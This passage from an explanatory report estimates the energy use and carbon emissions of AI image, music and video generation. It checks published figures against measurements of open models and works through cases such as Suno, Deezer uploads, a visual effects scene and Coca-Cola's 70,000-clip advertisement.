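In Google's data, total energy use is 1.72 times that of the working chips. Applying that ratio to the last two rows gives about 0.09 and 2.2 watt-hours. Both are still below Bahi's values, partly because Chung and colleagues used the most efficient settings they found for each model.

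### Steps, resolution and batches

For a diffusion model, the energy of an image is approximately:

energy per image ≈ number of steps × energy per step + energy to read the prompt and decompress the picture

The energy per step grows with the number of pixels, so doubling both the width and the height of an image takes about four times as much energy, or more in models where attention accounts for much of the computation.

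The number of denoising steps can affect energy use more than the size of the model. In tests by Chung and colleagues, Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion parameters and 50 steps, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion parameters and 28 steps. Across all the image models they tested, energy per image varied 20-fold.

Batching probably saves less energy for images than for text, because denoising already keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while generating text for one user does not. In *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025), a formula based on the number of operations predicted energy use with high accuracy within each model design, which supports this explanation. heise online's *AI Image Generators* describes experiments of this kind with Stable Diffusion, Flux and Qwen, in which researchers varied the number of steps, resolution, numerical precision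 and hardware.

AI Energy Score lists 12 open image models, which used between 0.19 and 1.64 watt-hours of chip energy per image in February 2025. The standard version of Stable Diffusion XL used the most, while its Turbo version, which needs only a few steps, used 0.39 watt-hours. Including the rest of the system, based on Google's ratio, raises the range to 0.3 to 2.8 watt-hours. Bahi's central value is 1.2 watt-hours, from only three estimates. These are all open models, and commercial generators could use considerably more or less.

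Carbon Trust and many others still use an older figure of 2.91 watt-hours per image. It comes from *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023), which tested popular open models on Nvidia A100s, one image at a time. A few demanding models raised this average well above the median of 1.35 watt-hours, and the most energy-intensive used 11.49. The study was valuable as the first systematic comparison of its kind, but 2.91 is no longer a good estimate for a typical image. In the earlier example with 10 billion images, replacing it with 1.2 would raise training's share of the energy per image from 11% to 23%.

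### The claim of 300 grams per image

*Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (Marks, MacCormack and Li, 2026) states that generating a single image emits 300 grams of CO2e. On the average American grid, at 410 grams per kilowatt-hour, that would take 0.73 kWh, about 250 times the 2.91 watt-hours above. An H100 drawing its full 700 watts would need more than an hour to use that much energy, but image generators usually finish in seconds.

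Marks and colleagues cite *Power Hungry Processing*, by Luccioni and colleagues. Its first chart shows emissions in grams per 1,000 queries, which Marks and colleagues appear to have read as grams per query. Their other numbers have the same problem. They give 0.4 grams for classifying one text, whereas Luccioni and colleagues give about 0.6 grams for 1,000 runs of models that do this kind of task. The 300 grams per image that Marks and colleagues report should therefore be 0.3 grams. Multiplying the study's average electricity use per image by the carbon intensity of its grid in Oregon gives 0.87 grams, which is higher but still far below 300.

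The mistake grows in the paper's main example, an imaginary villain who deceives 100,000 people with ten seconds of generated video each. At 15 images per second and 300 grams per image, each person's video emits 45 kilograms. Marks and colleagues give the total as 4.5 megatons, but 45 kilograms times 100,000 is 4,500 tonnes. Correcting the figure per image as well brings it down to 4.5 tonnes, a millionth of the published number. (Video models don't make each frame as a separate picture, so even this is only a correction of the arithmetic.)

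Their broader argument, that more efficient models lead people to generate more, doesn't depend on the 300-gram figure, but they need that figure to compare the villain's ten seconds with a year of emissions from 1.2 coal-fired power plants.

### An experiment with designers

People rarely keep the first image they generate, so the way a tool presents drafts affects the energy per finished picture. In *Towards Sustainable Creativity Support*, Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025) asked 24 design students to create characters for four kinds of story, with about five minutes for each. Every student used four versions of an image generator based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two versions produced one image per prompt, and the other two produced four. In each pair, one version ran all 30 denoising steps, while the other paused after 20 and showed a slightly noisy picture that the student could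 choose to finish.

Pausing at 20 steps saved an average of 0.84 watt-hours per task, and showing one image instead of four saved 1.8 watt-hours. The students rated each version on a standard questionnaire for creativity tools, and the ratings didn't differ significantly. Because only 24 students took part, this is weak evidence that the versions supported creativity equally well. In interviews, 20 of the 24 preferred getting four images, mainly because they could compare them, and 15 preferred finished images to noisy ones.

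Most of the students disliked the change that saved more energy. Partial denoising looks more promising because it saves energy and still offers a choice of four images, and the version with four noisy images seemed to need fewer prompts. Some students also liked the noisy images better once they learned that they were meant to save energy. Midjourney already does something similar with resolution, offering four small images and enlarging only the one the user selects.

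Thirteen students said they didn't consider the environment when using AI tools, and 17 saw it mainly as a matter for companies. But 17 also wanted the tools to show their environmental impact.

### The Ghibli-style images

In 2025, social media filled with AI pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. *Quantifying the Climate Risk of Generative AI* (Kausar, Latif and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the trend used 4,309 MWh and emitted 2,068 tonnes of CO2. That is within the range of estimates for training Llama 4 Scout.

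Kausar and colleagues based their estimate on three inputs. They took the number of images from public activity on social platforms, corrected for duplicates and irrelevant posts, and the energy per image from simulations of different devices, software and resolutions. For emissions, they used the carbon intensity of each region's electricity, and their totals imply an average of 480 grams per kilowatt-hour.

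Energy per image is the weakest of the three, because the paper's own background tables disagree about it. One gives emissions per image for several countries, and dividing these by each country's carbon intensity always gives about 165 watt-hours. Another gives 10 watt-hours for DALL·E 2 and 15 for Stable Diffusion. The number of images behind the total would have to be very different in each case:

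| Energy per image | Images needed to reach 4,309 MWh |
|---|---|
| 165 Wh (implied by the table of countries) | 26 million |
| 10 to 15 Wh (table of models) | 290 to 430 million |
| 1.2 Wh (Bahi's central value) | 3.6 billion |

If people made 290 to 430 million such images at 1.2 watt-hours each, the trend used roughly 350 to 520 MWh, about a tenth of the published 4,309 MWh. The count is uncertain because public posts miss images that people made but never shared, but the published figure is probably too high unless people made billions of images. The estimate still shows that a trend lasting a few months could use as much electricity as training a model.

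### Compared with human writers and illustrators

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) calculated in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e than a person when writing a page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less when creating an illustration.

"The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans" estimates the emissions of human work by dividing a person's yearly emissions by the hours in a year and multiplying by the time the work takes. An American's 15 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year is 1.7 kilograms an hour. At 300 words an hour, a rate taken from Mark Twain, a 250-word page takes 0.8 hours and emits about 1,400 grams. An illustration takes 3.2 hours and emits about 5,500 grams. For someone living in India, where yearly emissions per person are much lower, the figures are about 180 and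 690 grams. The paper puts a ChatGPT query at 2.2 grams, most of it a share of the emissions from training, and an AI-generated image at about 2 grams.

The headline ratios shouldn't guide a decision about who does a job. An illustrator who loses a commission still eats, heats a home and travels, so giving the job to a model adds the model's emissions and removes almost none of the illustrator's.

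Tomlinson and colleagues also compared AI with the computer a person would use. This avoids the problem, because the computer could be switched off. A 75-watt laptop running for 0.8 hours uses 60 watt-hours and emits about 27 grams, still 12 times their figure for a query. The 3.2 hours for an illustration take 240 watt-hours, as much as generating 200 images at Bahi's 1.2 watt-hours each. This comparison is a much better argument for AI's advantage, but the advantage it shows is far smaller than the headline figure.

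Another objection is that a finished work takes many drafts. Generating an image uses so much less electricity than illustrating on a laptop that quite a few drafts would still use less, but the person who writes the prompts and compares the results also needs a computer. An hour of this work on the same laptop uses 75 watt-hours, more than generating 60 images does. AI therefore saves electricity mainly when it shortens someone's time at the screen. The headline method also has to include that person's emissions. An American who spends an hour prompting accounts for 1.7 kilograms, which reduces AI's advantage over the 5.5-kilogram illustration from thousands of times to about three times.

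The hardest objection to answer is that most generated images don't replace anything. Paludan and colleagues cite an estimate that people have generated more than 15 billion images since 2022. At 3.2 hours each, illustrators would have needed 48 billion hours to draw them, or 24 million years of full-time work. Nobody would have commissioned most of those pictures, so their emissions are additional. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such rebound effects, lost jobs and legal questions, and that AI can't substitute for people in every task. They maintain that AI can do some major activities with much lower emissions. That holds for a single page or picture that someone would otherwise have made at a computer, but it doesn't show that AI has lowered the emissions of writing or illustration as a whole.

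The result also doesn't carry over to every kind of writing. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites earlier research by the same team, which found that language models probably emit about ten times as much CO2 as manual work on comparable software tasks. Part of the reason may be that software often takes repeated rounds of generating and testing. A novelist who repeatedly sends a whole manuscript back to a reasoning model could lose the advantage in the same way.

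## Music and audio

Researchers have studied the energy use of music generation far less than that of text or image generation. The evidence consists of a few academic studies, mostly of small models, and scattered business information about commercial services such as Suno. Training a typical research model takes about 20 kWh, and the open audio generators that researchers have tested use roughly one watt-hour or less to produce ten seconds of sound. The only available figures for a full song from a commercial service are guesses, and they are probably far too high.

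### What music researchers report

*Green MIR?* (2024), by Holzapfel, Kaila and Jääskeläinen, is the fullest survey of the research. It covers 80 papers that introduced a music generator at ISMIR, the music information retrieval (MIR) conference, from 2017 to 2023. Of these, 60 reported neither the training time nor the hardware, 7 reported only the hardware, and 13 reported both.

Holzapfel and colleagues also searched the papers for "carbon", "kWh" and words related to energy, ecology, sustainability and the environment. They found nothing, presumably setting aside unrelated uses such as the energy of an audio signal. There is little sign that reporting is steadily improving. Six papers from 2022 gave full details of their training, but none from 2023 did, and only three from that year gave partial details.

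A second group of 33 papers, from 2022 and 2023, presented models that analyse music, for example by transcribing it. Thirteen of them gave full details, a much higher share than among the papers on generative models. However, Holzapfel and colleagues found this second group by searching for mentions of AI chips, which excluded papers that did not mention hardware.

For the 26 papers with full details, they used the GPU-hour method with the chips' rated power. The results are for a single training run:

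| Training energy | 13 generators | 13 analysis models |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 kWh | 0.3 kWh |
| Median | 12 kWh | 24 kWh |
| Highest | 4,375 kWh | 444 kWh |

The generators' median is lower partly because several of them produce musical notes rather than sound, which takes far less computing. Across both groups, the median is 18.46 kWh and the mean is 224.8 kWh. The mean is higher mostly because of one paper by Google researchers, on turning notes into recordings of several instruments, which accounts for three quarters of the total energy. That figure is rough, because the paper gave only the shortest and longest training times for its four models, and Holzapfel and colleagues took the midpoint. Training the models in that paper and two others from large companies used 5.11 MWh, about 87% of the energy for all 26 papers.

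### From one run to a whole conference

Holzapfel and colleagues then estimated the electricity behind all the models at one conference. At ISMIR 2023, 62 of 104 papers trained a model. Some of those models were very small, so the estimate assumes that half of the papers, or 52, trained a neural network of ordinary size:

52 papers × 18.46 kWh × 20 ≈ 19.2 MWh

The factor of 20 covers experiments and failed runs, and comes from Strubell and colleagues, who found that tuning a model took 24 times the energy of training it once. No one knew where the chips were, so Holzapfel and colleagues used the average electricity mix of the countries where the authors worked. The result is 7.6 tonnes of CO2, at about 395 grams per kilowatt-hour.

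They call this estimate very conservative. The main reason is that it multiplies a median, which underestimates the total here. With the mean, the same calculation gives 234 MWh and about 92 tonnes. The mean depends heavily on the Google paper, and leaving that paper out gives 61 MWh. If the papers that gave full details are typical of the rest, 60 to 230 MWh is a better guess for a conference than 19.2 MWh.

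Holzapfel and colleagues compare their 7.6 tonnes with 85 tonnes for training GPT-3, which is the older and much lower of two GPT-3 estimates. Their conference estimate is 67 times smaller than the later GPT-3 estimate of 1,287 MWh.

Two projects from 2026 give some idea of whether 20 is a reasonable multiplier. *Investigating the Performance and Energy Costs of Replicating Band-Split RNN* (Magron, Serizel and Douwes, 2026) describes rebuilding a published model that separates a song into vocals, bass, drums and everything else. The best version took 456 kWh to train, but the whole project took 24.2 MWh, 53 times as much. That is more than the estimate for an entire conference, partly because the project's total includes a PUE of 1.5. Without it, the total would be about 16 MWh.

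The original developers had not released their full code, so the team used much of the electricity working out the original method by trial and error. Some also went into the team's own programming mistakes, which they say are common. In one test, letting a model train for longer before stopping improved the separation by only 0.2 decibels but used 54% more electricity.

The multiplier was much lower for *D-Composer* (2026), a project on transcribing drum recordings. Training its two models once each takes 54 kWh, and about 20 runs took 396 kWh, about seven times as much. The paper describes this total as 175% of the mean for ISMIR papers, but that mean is for one training run, so the comparison makes the project look more wasteful than it was. With the multiplier of 20, a typical ISMIR paper comes to 369 kWh, almost the same as *D-Composer*.

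Given ratios of 7 and 53, the multiplier of 20 seems reasonable for a whole conference but could be badly wrong for any one paper.

### Better sound for more electricity

Researchers usually judge audio models by how good they sound. Douwes, Esling and Briot (2021), in *Energy Consumption of Deep Generative Audio Models*, proposed ranking them by both quality and energy use. Only five of the 25 papers they started with, all on models that produce speech or music, gave both the hardware and the full training time. From the chips' rated power, they estimated that those five models each took between 24 and 82 kWh to train. They retrained one on a different chip, and it took 65 kWh instead of the estimated 52.

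Their ranking uses an idea from economics called Pareto optimality. A model drops out if another one sounds at least as good and uses no more energy, and is strictly better on one of the two. The models that remain are all reasonable choices, depending on how much someone cares about each. Douwes and colleagues applied this to five versions of WaveFlow, a model that generates speech. The ratings come from listeners in the original WaveFlow study:

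| Version | Rating out of 5 | Training | Generating 100 seconds of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 | 408 kWh | 1.3 Wh |
| 2 | 4.32 | 438 kWh | 1.4 Wh |
| 3 | 4.34 | 725 kWh | 2.4 Wh |
| 4 | 4.38 | 645 kWh | 2.5 Wh |
| 5 | 4.43 | 1,011 kWh | 3.9 Wh |

Version 4 sounds better than version 3 and took less electricity to train, so version 3 is ruled out when the versions are compared on sound quality and training energy. Version 3 remains an option when they are compared on sound quality and generation energy, because it uses slightly less energy than version 4 to generate audio. From version 1 to version 5, the rating rises by 0.17 points while the energy used to generate audio nearly triples.

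The training figures understate the difference in energy use between the versions, because time constraints limited the largest to one million steps, while the smallest trained for three million. At three million steps, the largest would have used about 3,000 kWh, more than seven times as much as version 1.

Passoni and colleagues (2025), in *Diffused Responsibility*, made a similar comparison for diffusion models that generate sound from text. They tested seven open models: AudioLDM, Make-an-Audio and Tango, the successor to each, and Stability AI's Stable Audio Open. Generating a ten-second clip with 100 denoising steps on an Nvidia A40 chip took from 2.6 seconds with Make-an-Audio 2 to 12.1 seconds with Tango 2. Stable Audio Open took 8.2 seconds. The chip is rated at 300 watts, according to *Normalizing energy consumption for hardware-independent evaluation* (2024), so it used at most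 0.2 watt-hours per clip with Make-an-Audio 2, 0.7 with Stable Audio Open and 1.0 with Tango 2.

Energy use rose linearly with the number of steps, from 10 up to 200. Passoni and colleagues scored the clips with two automatic measures, one that compares the generated sounds as a group with real recordings and one that checks how well each clip matches its description. Most of the best combinations of quality and energy used between 10 and 50 steps. Only one used 100, and none used 150 or 200. Lowering the setting from 100 steps to 25 would save about three quarters of the energy, often with little loss by these measures. No listeners took part, though, and a musician might hear differences that the measures miss.

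Energy use also depended heavily on the choice of model. AudioLDM used the least energy throughout. The two Tango models used the most, but matched the descriptions well. Stable Audio Open came closest to real recordings on one of the two test collections. AudioLDM 2 and Make-an-Audio 2 tended to use more energy than the versions they replaced. Generating two clips at once instead of one saved a good deal of energy per clip, but going beyond five saved little more. People who want several versions of a sound to choose from can therefore save energy by generating them together.

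These results are hard to compare with the WaveFlow figures because the chips differ. One common fix is to run the same reference model on both chips and scale the energy figures by the ratio of its energy use on each. *Normalizing energy consumption for hardware-independent evaluation* reports tests of this method with 43 small audio models on four chips. A light reference model gave poor results for heavy models, and a heavy one gave poor results for light models, so the paper recommends using one of each. Even then, the fit was only moderate for one pair of chips.

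### Commercial song generators

Unlike a ten-second clip, a song from Suno lasts several minutes, usually has vocals, and is made by several models. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Shulman, Suno's chief executive, explains that language models first write the lyrics and expand the user's request into a description of the style. Suno's own model then generates the sound autoregressively, which means piece by piece from start to finish, much as a chatbot writes text. The findings about denoising steps therefore don't apply to it.

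Shulman also says that "the models are pretty small" and that music is "really not a scale problem". The founders first calculated that generating good music would take far more computing than they could afford, but then they found a way to compress sound very efficiently. A small model would use less energy per song, but the remark doesn't include a parameter count, and a company can still spend a great deal on experiments with small models.

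The most concrete information about Suno's computing comes from investment documents. Robinson, in *Documents*, reported for Billboard that they show $32 million of spending on computing power since January 2024 and $2,000 on training data. If Suno rented H100s at $2 to $4 an hour, $32 million would pay for 8 to 16 million GPU-hours. At the 1.24 kilowatts per chip in the fuller estimate for Llama 4 Scout, they would use about 10 to 20 GWh, compared with 6.2 GWh for Scout. This range is an upper limit for training the released models, because the money also had to cover experiments and may have covered generating songs for users.

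Outsiders lack the inputs to check this with the FLOP method. According to The Decoder's *AI music startup Suno doubles its valuation to $5.4 billion*, Suno has asked a US court to keep the exact size of its training data sealed in a case brought by record companies, arguing that disclosure would help competitors. No environmental data has been published for Suno's rival Udio, according to the online calculator Know Your Compute. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours covers text prompts to its chatbot, not its music models. Passoni and colleagues could measure Stable Audio Open because Stability AI has released its parameters.

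The figures that fill this gap are poor. Know Your Compute puts a 30-second clip from Udio at about 70 watt-hours, which it describes as an extrapolation from chip running time. *The Environmental Cost of AI Music*, a page on the website of Mureka, another song generator, gives 50 to 100 watt-hours per minute of music. It also gives 100 to 200 watt-hours per image, about a hundred times what measurements of open models show. A radio feature, Q107's *Ongoing History Daily*, claims that a typical AI system takes 2.7 billion watts (2.7 gigawatts) to process a few sentences, which is more than OpenAI's entire computing capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

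Suno's finances provide a check on the two estimates for songs. The service makes 7 million songs a day, according to an investor presentation cited by Billboard, and The Decoder reports that it is on track for $300 million in annual revenue. If the average song lasts three minutes and Suno rents its chips at $2 an hour, Know Your Compute's rate for Udio implies 420 watt-hours per song and about $1.7 billion in chip time a year. Mureka's lower rate implies about $620 million a year, still about twice Suno's revenue. Neither rate can be right for Suno unless its songs are much shorter or its chips far cheaper than assumed.

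### The tracks that reach Deezer

The best public count of finished AI music comes from Deezer, a French streaming service whose software recognises the output of the main song generators. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. The daily number was 60,000 in January and 75,000 in April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*.

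An estimate of the electricity used to generate these tracks has to rely on energy figures from research models. Scaling the clips measured by Passoni and colleagues to a three-minute song gives about 1 watt-hour of chip energy for the most efficient model at 25 steps and about 18 for the least efficient at 100 steps. Adding energy for the rest of the system, in the same proportion as in Google's data centres, gives roughly 2 to 30 watt-hours. Commercial models could fall outside this range because they work differently and produce higher-quality sound.

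The table shows annual electricity use at three values within the range. The second column assumes that people make ten songs for each one they upload. The last column covers all songs made on Suno, at 7 million a day.

| Electricity per song | Tracks uploaded to Deezer | With ten attempts per track | All songs made on Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Wh | 66 MWh | 660 MWh | 5,100 MWh |
| 10 Wh | 330 MWh | 3,300 MWh | 26,000 MWh |
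| 30 Wh | 990 MWh | 9,900 MWh | 77,000 MWh |

On the average American grid, generating the uploaded tracks would emit between 27 and 400 tonnes of CO2e a year. Even at the high end, a year of generation would use less than a sixth of the electricity used to train Llama 4 Scout.

The top of the range is probably too high for Suno. At 30 watt-hours per song, the company would need about $124 million of chip time a year, but it reportedly spent $32 million on all its computing over a period that began in January 2024. At 10 watt-hours, it would need about $41 million a year, which is easier to reconcile with the reported spending.

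People upload only a small part of the music they generate. Suno alone makes almost 80 songs for every AI track that reaches Deezer, so multiplying the uploads by ten would still miss most of Suno's output. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different dates and Deezer also receives tracks from other generators. However, *Data‑Driven Analysis of Text‑Conditioning in AI‑Generated Music* (2026) also puts the output of commercial platforms at millions of recordings a day.

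These totals exclude training, storage and playback. Storage could use almost as much energy as generation does at the low end of the range. Deezer detected 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. At 20 megabytes each and the storage rate that the Noor team assumed, keeping them would take about 83 MWh a year, and other streaming services hold copies of many of the same tracks. Few people listen to these tracks. Wendel puts their share of streams at 1 to 3%, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, faked to collect royalties.

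### From discs to files

Using only a few watt-hours per song doesn't guarantee a small total impact. Holzapfel and colleagues cite research by Kyle Devine and Matt Brennan showing that the music industry's greenhouse gas emissions rose when listeners moved from records, cassettes and CDs to digital files, even though its use of plastic fell to a fraction of what it had been. Many people had expected the move to reduce the industry's environmental impact.

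The usual explanation is a rebound effect, in which something becomes so cheap and convenient that people use much more of it. A CD took plastic and transport once, and replaying it took only a little electricity at home. A streaming service has to store its whole catalogue and often sends a song across the network every time someone plays it. The size of the increase depends on how much electricity networks and data centres use per song. That has fallen as equipment has improved, so streaming may compare better today than it did when Devine and Brennan made the comparison.

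Song generators change how people make music, whereas the earlier change was mainly in how people get it. As with illustrations, a generated song can save electricity if it replaces work at a computer. Twenty hours of work on a 75-watt laptop uses 1.5 kWh, enough to generate 150 songs at 10 watt-hours each.

Most generated songs probably don't replace such work. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Shulman says that 90% of Suno's users on any given day create something, mostly for the fun of making it rather than to use it elsewhere. He compares the service to gaming more than to Spotify. If he is right, the electricity for most of these songs adds to what the music industry already uses, although some of it may replace electricity that users would otherwise have used on a games console.

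## Video

Generating a five-second clip with a popular open video model takes about 90 watt-hours, as much as generating nine songs at 10 watt-hours each. Other open models use from a fraction of a watt-hour to more than 400. Professional teams generate far more clips than they use. In three productions with published counts, they generated between 926 and 70,000 clips.

### Why a clip takes more energy than a picture

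Most video models denoise all the frames of a clip together, because faces and objects would change shape between frames if each frame were generated separately. This takes far more computation than generating one picture.

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked out how much larger for the smaller version of Alibaba's Wan 2.1, which was then the most downloaded text-to-video model on Hugging Face. Wan compresses the clip and cuts it into patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels and about four frames:

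patches = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

A single 720p picture has 3,600 patches. Wan's standard clip, which has 81 frames and lasts 5.4 seconds, has 76,500 patches, or 21 times as many. In the attention step, the model compares every patch with every other one, so the clip needs 450 times as many comparisons. Other parts of the calculation grow in proportion to the number of patches. Overall, the clip takes about 100 times as much computing as one picture.

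The model runs the whole calculation twice at each of 50 denoising steps, once with the user's prompt and once without, because comparing the two results makes the clip follow the prompt more closely. By the paper's formulas, this takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. An H100 running at 45.6% of its theoretical speed needs 406 seconds for that, and at 700 watts it uses 79 watt-hours. The measured values were 410 seconds and 78.8 watt-hours. This close match is partly expected, because Delavande and colleagues derived the 45.6% from the same set of experiments.

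The formulas also show how the energy changes with the settings:

| Change to the standard clip | Energy |
|---|---|
| Twice as many denoising steps | 2 times |
| Twice as many frames | 3.5 times |
| 1080p instead of 720p | 4.6 times |
| Twice the height and twice the width | 14 times |

Energy is proportional to the number of steps and grows with nearly the square of both the number of frames and the number of pixels in each frame. Delavande and colleagues tested this with up to 200 steps, up to 100 frames and resolutions up to 3520 × 1980. On average, the predicted energy was off by 2% for steps, 7% for frames and 12% for resolution.

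Wan pads or cuts every prompt to the same length, then does the same amount of arithmetic whether the clip shows an empty room or a battle.

### Seven open models

Delavande and colleagues also ran seven open models on one H100 at their default settings, with 50 prompts each. The totals below include the chip, the ordinary processor and an estimate for memory:

| Model | Clip | Steps | Energy per clip | Energy per second of video |
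|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 1.6 s, 512 × 512 | 4 | 0.14 Wh | 0.09 Wh |
| LTX-Video | 5.0 s, 704 × 512 | 40 | 3.7 Wh | 0.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-2B | 6.1 s, 720 × 480 | 50 | 9.7 Wh | 1.6 Wh |
| CogVideoX-5B | 6.1 s, 720 × 480 | 50 | 25 Wh | 4.1 Wh |
| Mochi 1 | 2.8 s, 848 × 480 | 64 | 52 Wh | 19 Wh |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 5.4 s, 1280 × 720 | 50 | 90 Wh | 17 Wh |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters | 5.4 s, 1280 × 720 | 50 | 415 Wh | 77 Wh |

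The highest figure is nearly 3,000 times the lowest. Settings explain only part of the differences. With LTX-Video's resolution, frame count and number of steps, the smaller Wan model would still use about 27 watt-hours by its own formulas, seven times what LTX-Video used. The rest must come from the design of the models. Delavande and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the clips, so the table doesn't show whether a director would accept the lower-energy one.

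A commercial service could use less energy than this to run the same model. Wan's developers describe two speedups that the tested version lacks. Reusing intermediate results makes generation up to 1.62 times as fast, and storing numbers with less precision makes it about 1.27 times as fast. If these gains multiply and energy use falls in proportion, 90 watt-hours becomes 44. However, the measurements leave out cooling, idle machines, and the sound that services such as Google's Veo generate along with the picture. Nobody has published measurements for Veo or the other leading closed models, which may be much larger.

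The paper concludes that a clip takes about 30 times as much energy as an image. That ratio compares the smaller Wan model with the older average of 2.9 watt-hours per image. The ratio would be 75 with Bahi's newer value of 1.2 watt-hours, and 3 with LTX-Video as the video model, so no single ratio is very useful.

### From electricity to a carbon figure

Carbon Trust's estimate of 50 to 100 grams of CO2e per clip is for the smaller Wan model at its standard settings. It starts from the electricity the chip uses and adds about 30% for other equipment and cooling, which gives 102 watt-hours, or 42 grams on the average American grid. Training adds 4 to 42 grams, and making the hardware adds 2 to 4. The total before rounding is 49 to 88 grams.

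Nearly all of the range therefore comes from training, whose emissions Carbon Trust assumed to be between 10% and 100% of those from generating clips. It found no studies of emissions from training video models, and the leading developers publish no figures and gave it none when asked. Its evidence was for language models, whose training emissions ranged from tens of tonnes to about 10,000 tonnes.

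At least one video model has a published figure, the 19 tonnes that Stable Video Diffusion's developer disclosed. That model is an early one that makes short clips, so its figure is a weak guide to Veo's. A ratio taken from language models is also a weak guide, because it depends on how many people use a model and how much energy each output takes. The 10% to 100% range is best read as a placeholder.

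Generating the same clip on French electricity, at 64 grams per kilowatt-hour, would emit about 6.5 grams instead of 42. By Carbon Trust's method, the total falls to between 10 and 17 grams, but the method scales training emissions with generation emissions, so it assumes that the model was also trained on French electricity. If the model was trained in the United States, the 4 to 42 grams from training would stay the same wherever the user generated the clip.

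### A visual effects scene

The most detailed account of AI video in a real production is also from Carbon Trust. A crew had filmed a fast-moving scene for a streaming series at a location with a plain background, and a visual effects studio used generative AI to add a more complex setting that would have been hard to film. The finished scene lasts 53 seconds at 2160p (4K).

The studio first used cloud services to restyle individual frames and generate clean backgrounds. It then restyled the footage with open video models on its own workstations. The clips were 720p, and another AI model enlarged the chosen ones to 2160p at the end. Artists still combined the layers by conventional methods.

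The alternative was to build the setting as a 3D model and render it, with computers calculating the light in every frame. The studio had kept this as its backup plan, so it is a fairer comparison than an outdated method would be. Carbon Trust counted only what differed between the two approaches after filming, including the artists' computers, the manufacture of the hardware and a share of the models' training.

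| | Generative AI, as done | Generative AI, three times the attempts | 3D rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips generated | 2,137 | 6,411 | none |
| Workstation hours | 2,935 | 8,805 | 66,000–201,000 |
| Workstation electricity | 794 kWh | 2,381 kWh | 16,800–51,100 kWh |
| Emissions on the US grid | 900–2,100 kg | 2,000–5,500 kg | 8,500–25,000 kg |

The AI version emitted less in all of these combinations. The difference is at least fourfold for the work as the studio did it, but could shrink to a factor of 1.5 with three times as many attempts.

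Training again accounts for most of the uncertainty in the AI figure, which ranges from 900 to 2,100 kg. For the open models on the studio's workstations, Carbon Trust's lowest guess for training adds about 1 kg to the scene and its highest adds about 1,000 kg. The rate used for cloud video also looks too low. Carbon Trust gives 494 watt-hours for an eight-second clip, but its figure for emissions per second implies about a third less. Correcting this would add 50 to 95 kg, too little to affect the comparison.

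The rendering figure has a different weakness. The studio measured most of the electricity used for the AI version, but it never rendered the scene, so it estimated the rendering hours from similar past projects. The estimate has a wide range because producers ask for changes, and each change means rendering a shot again.

Carbon Trust warns against applying the result to other productions, because it covers one scene and estimates the electricity for the cloud clips with a formula for a single model. Modest changes could remove the advantage. If a British studio generated its clips at 1080p in American data centres instead of rendering on its own workstations, the emissions from the two approaches would be too close to tell apart. British electricity emits about half as much per kilowatt-hour as American electricity, and generating at the higher resolution takes much more energy.

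The comparison also depends on what the production would otherwise have done. Carbon Trust gives the example of documentaries that now include realistic historical scenes that would otherwise have been too expensive. All the emissions from generating those scenes are additional. The same would apply to the streaming series if the producers would have kept the plain background rather than spend tens of thousands of hours on rendering.

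### Coca-Cola's 70,000 clips

Coca-Cola's 2025 holiday advertisement is a remake of its older films of red trucks arriving in the snow. Mondal reports in *AI is a force multiplier, says Coca-Cola's Pratik Thakar amid holiday-ad backlash* that the studios Secret Level and Silverside AI made it with OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo 3 and Luma AI. The count of 70,000 clips comes from a promotional making-of video. The Grocer reports that two AI-generated voices in the video say five specialists produced and refined the clips in 30 days. That is 467 clips per person per day, or about one a minute over an eight-hour day, which is possible only if they requested several at a time.

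Both published estimates start from this number, but Joshi's 27 tonnes assumes 1,000 watt-hours per clip and Carbon Trust's 2.6 tonnes assumes 90. Other reasonable assumptions about a typical clip would widen the range further:

| Assumed clip | Electricity per clip | Total | Emissions on the US grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video, 5 seconds, 704 × 512 | 3.7 Wh | 0.26 MWh | 0.1 t |
| Smaller Wan model, 5.4 seconds, 15 frames per second, 720p | 90 Wh | 6.3 MWh | 2.6 t |
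| Same model, 8 seconds, 24 frames per second, 720p, with cooling | 494 Wh | 35 MWh | 14 t |
| Joshi's estimate | 1,000 Wh | 70 MWh | 27 t |
| Same Wan model, 8 seconds, 24 frames per second, 1080p, with cooling | 2,391 Wh | 167 MWh | 69 t |

The lower published estimate assumes clips at 15 frames per second, which is too jerky for a finished advertisement. If most of the clips were eight seconds long and ran at 24 frames per second, even a fairly small model would have used over five times as much electricity, so Joshi's figure is not obviously exaggerated. Coca-Cola could also easily have afforded the chip time. An H100 draws 700 watts and costs $2 to $4 an hour, so 70 MWh would come to $200,000 to $400,000. The figure could still be too high, because many of the clips may have been short, low-resolution drafts, and the commercial services may run more efficiently than the open models in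 the table.

Creative Moment's *Coca-Cola's effort looks decent, but are the AI grinches silenced?* reports that the team produced several versions of the film for different markets, so attributing all 70,000 clips to one minute on screen overstates that minute's emissions.

### A 30-second advertisement

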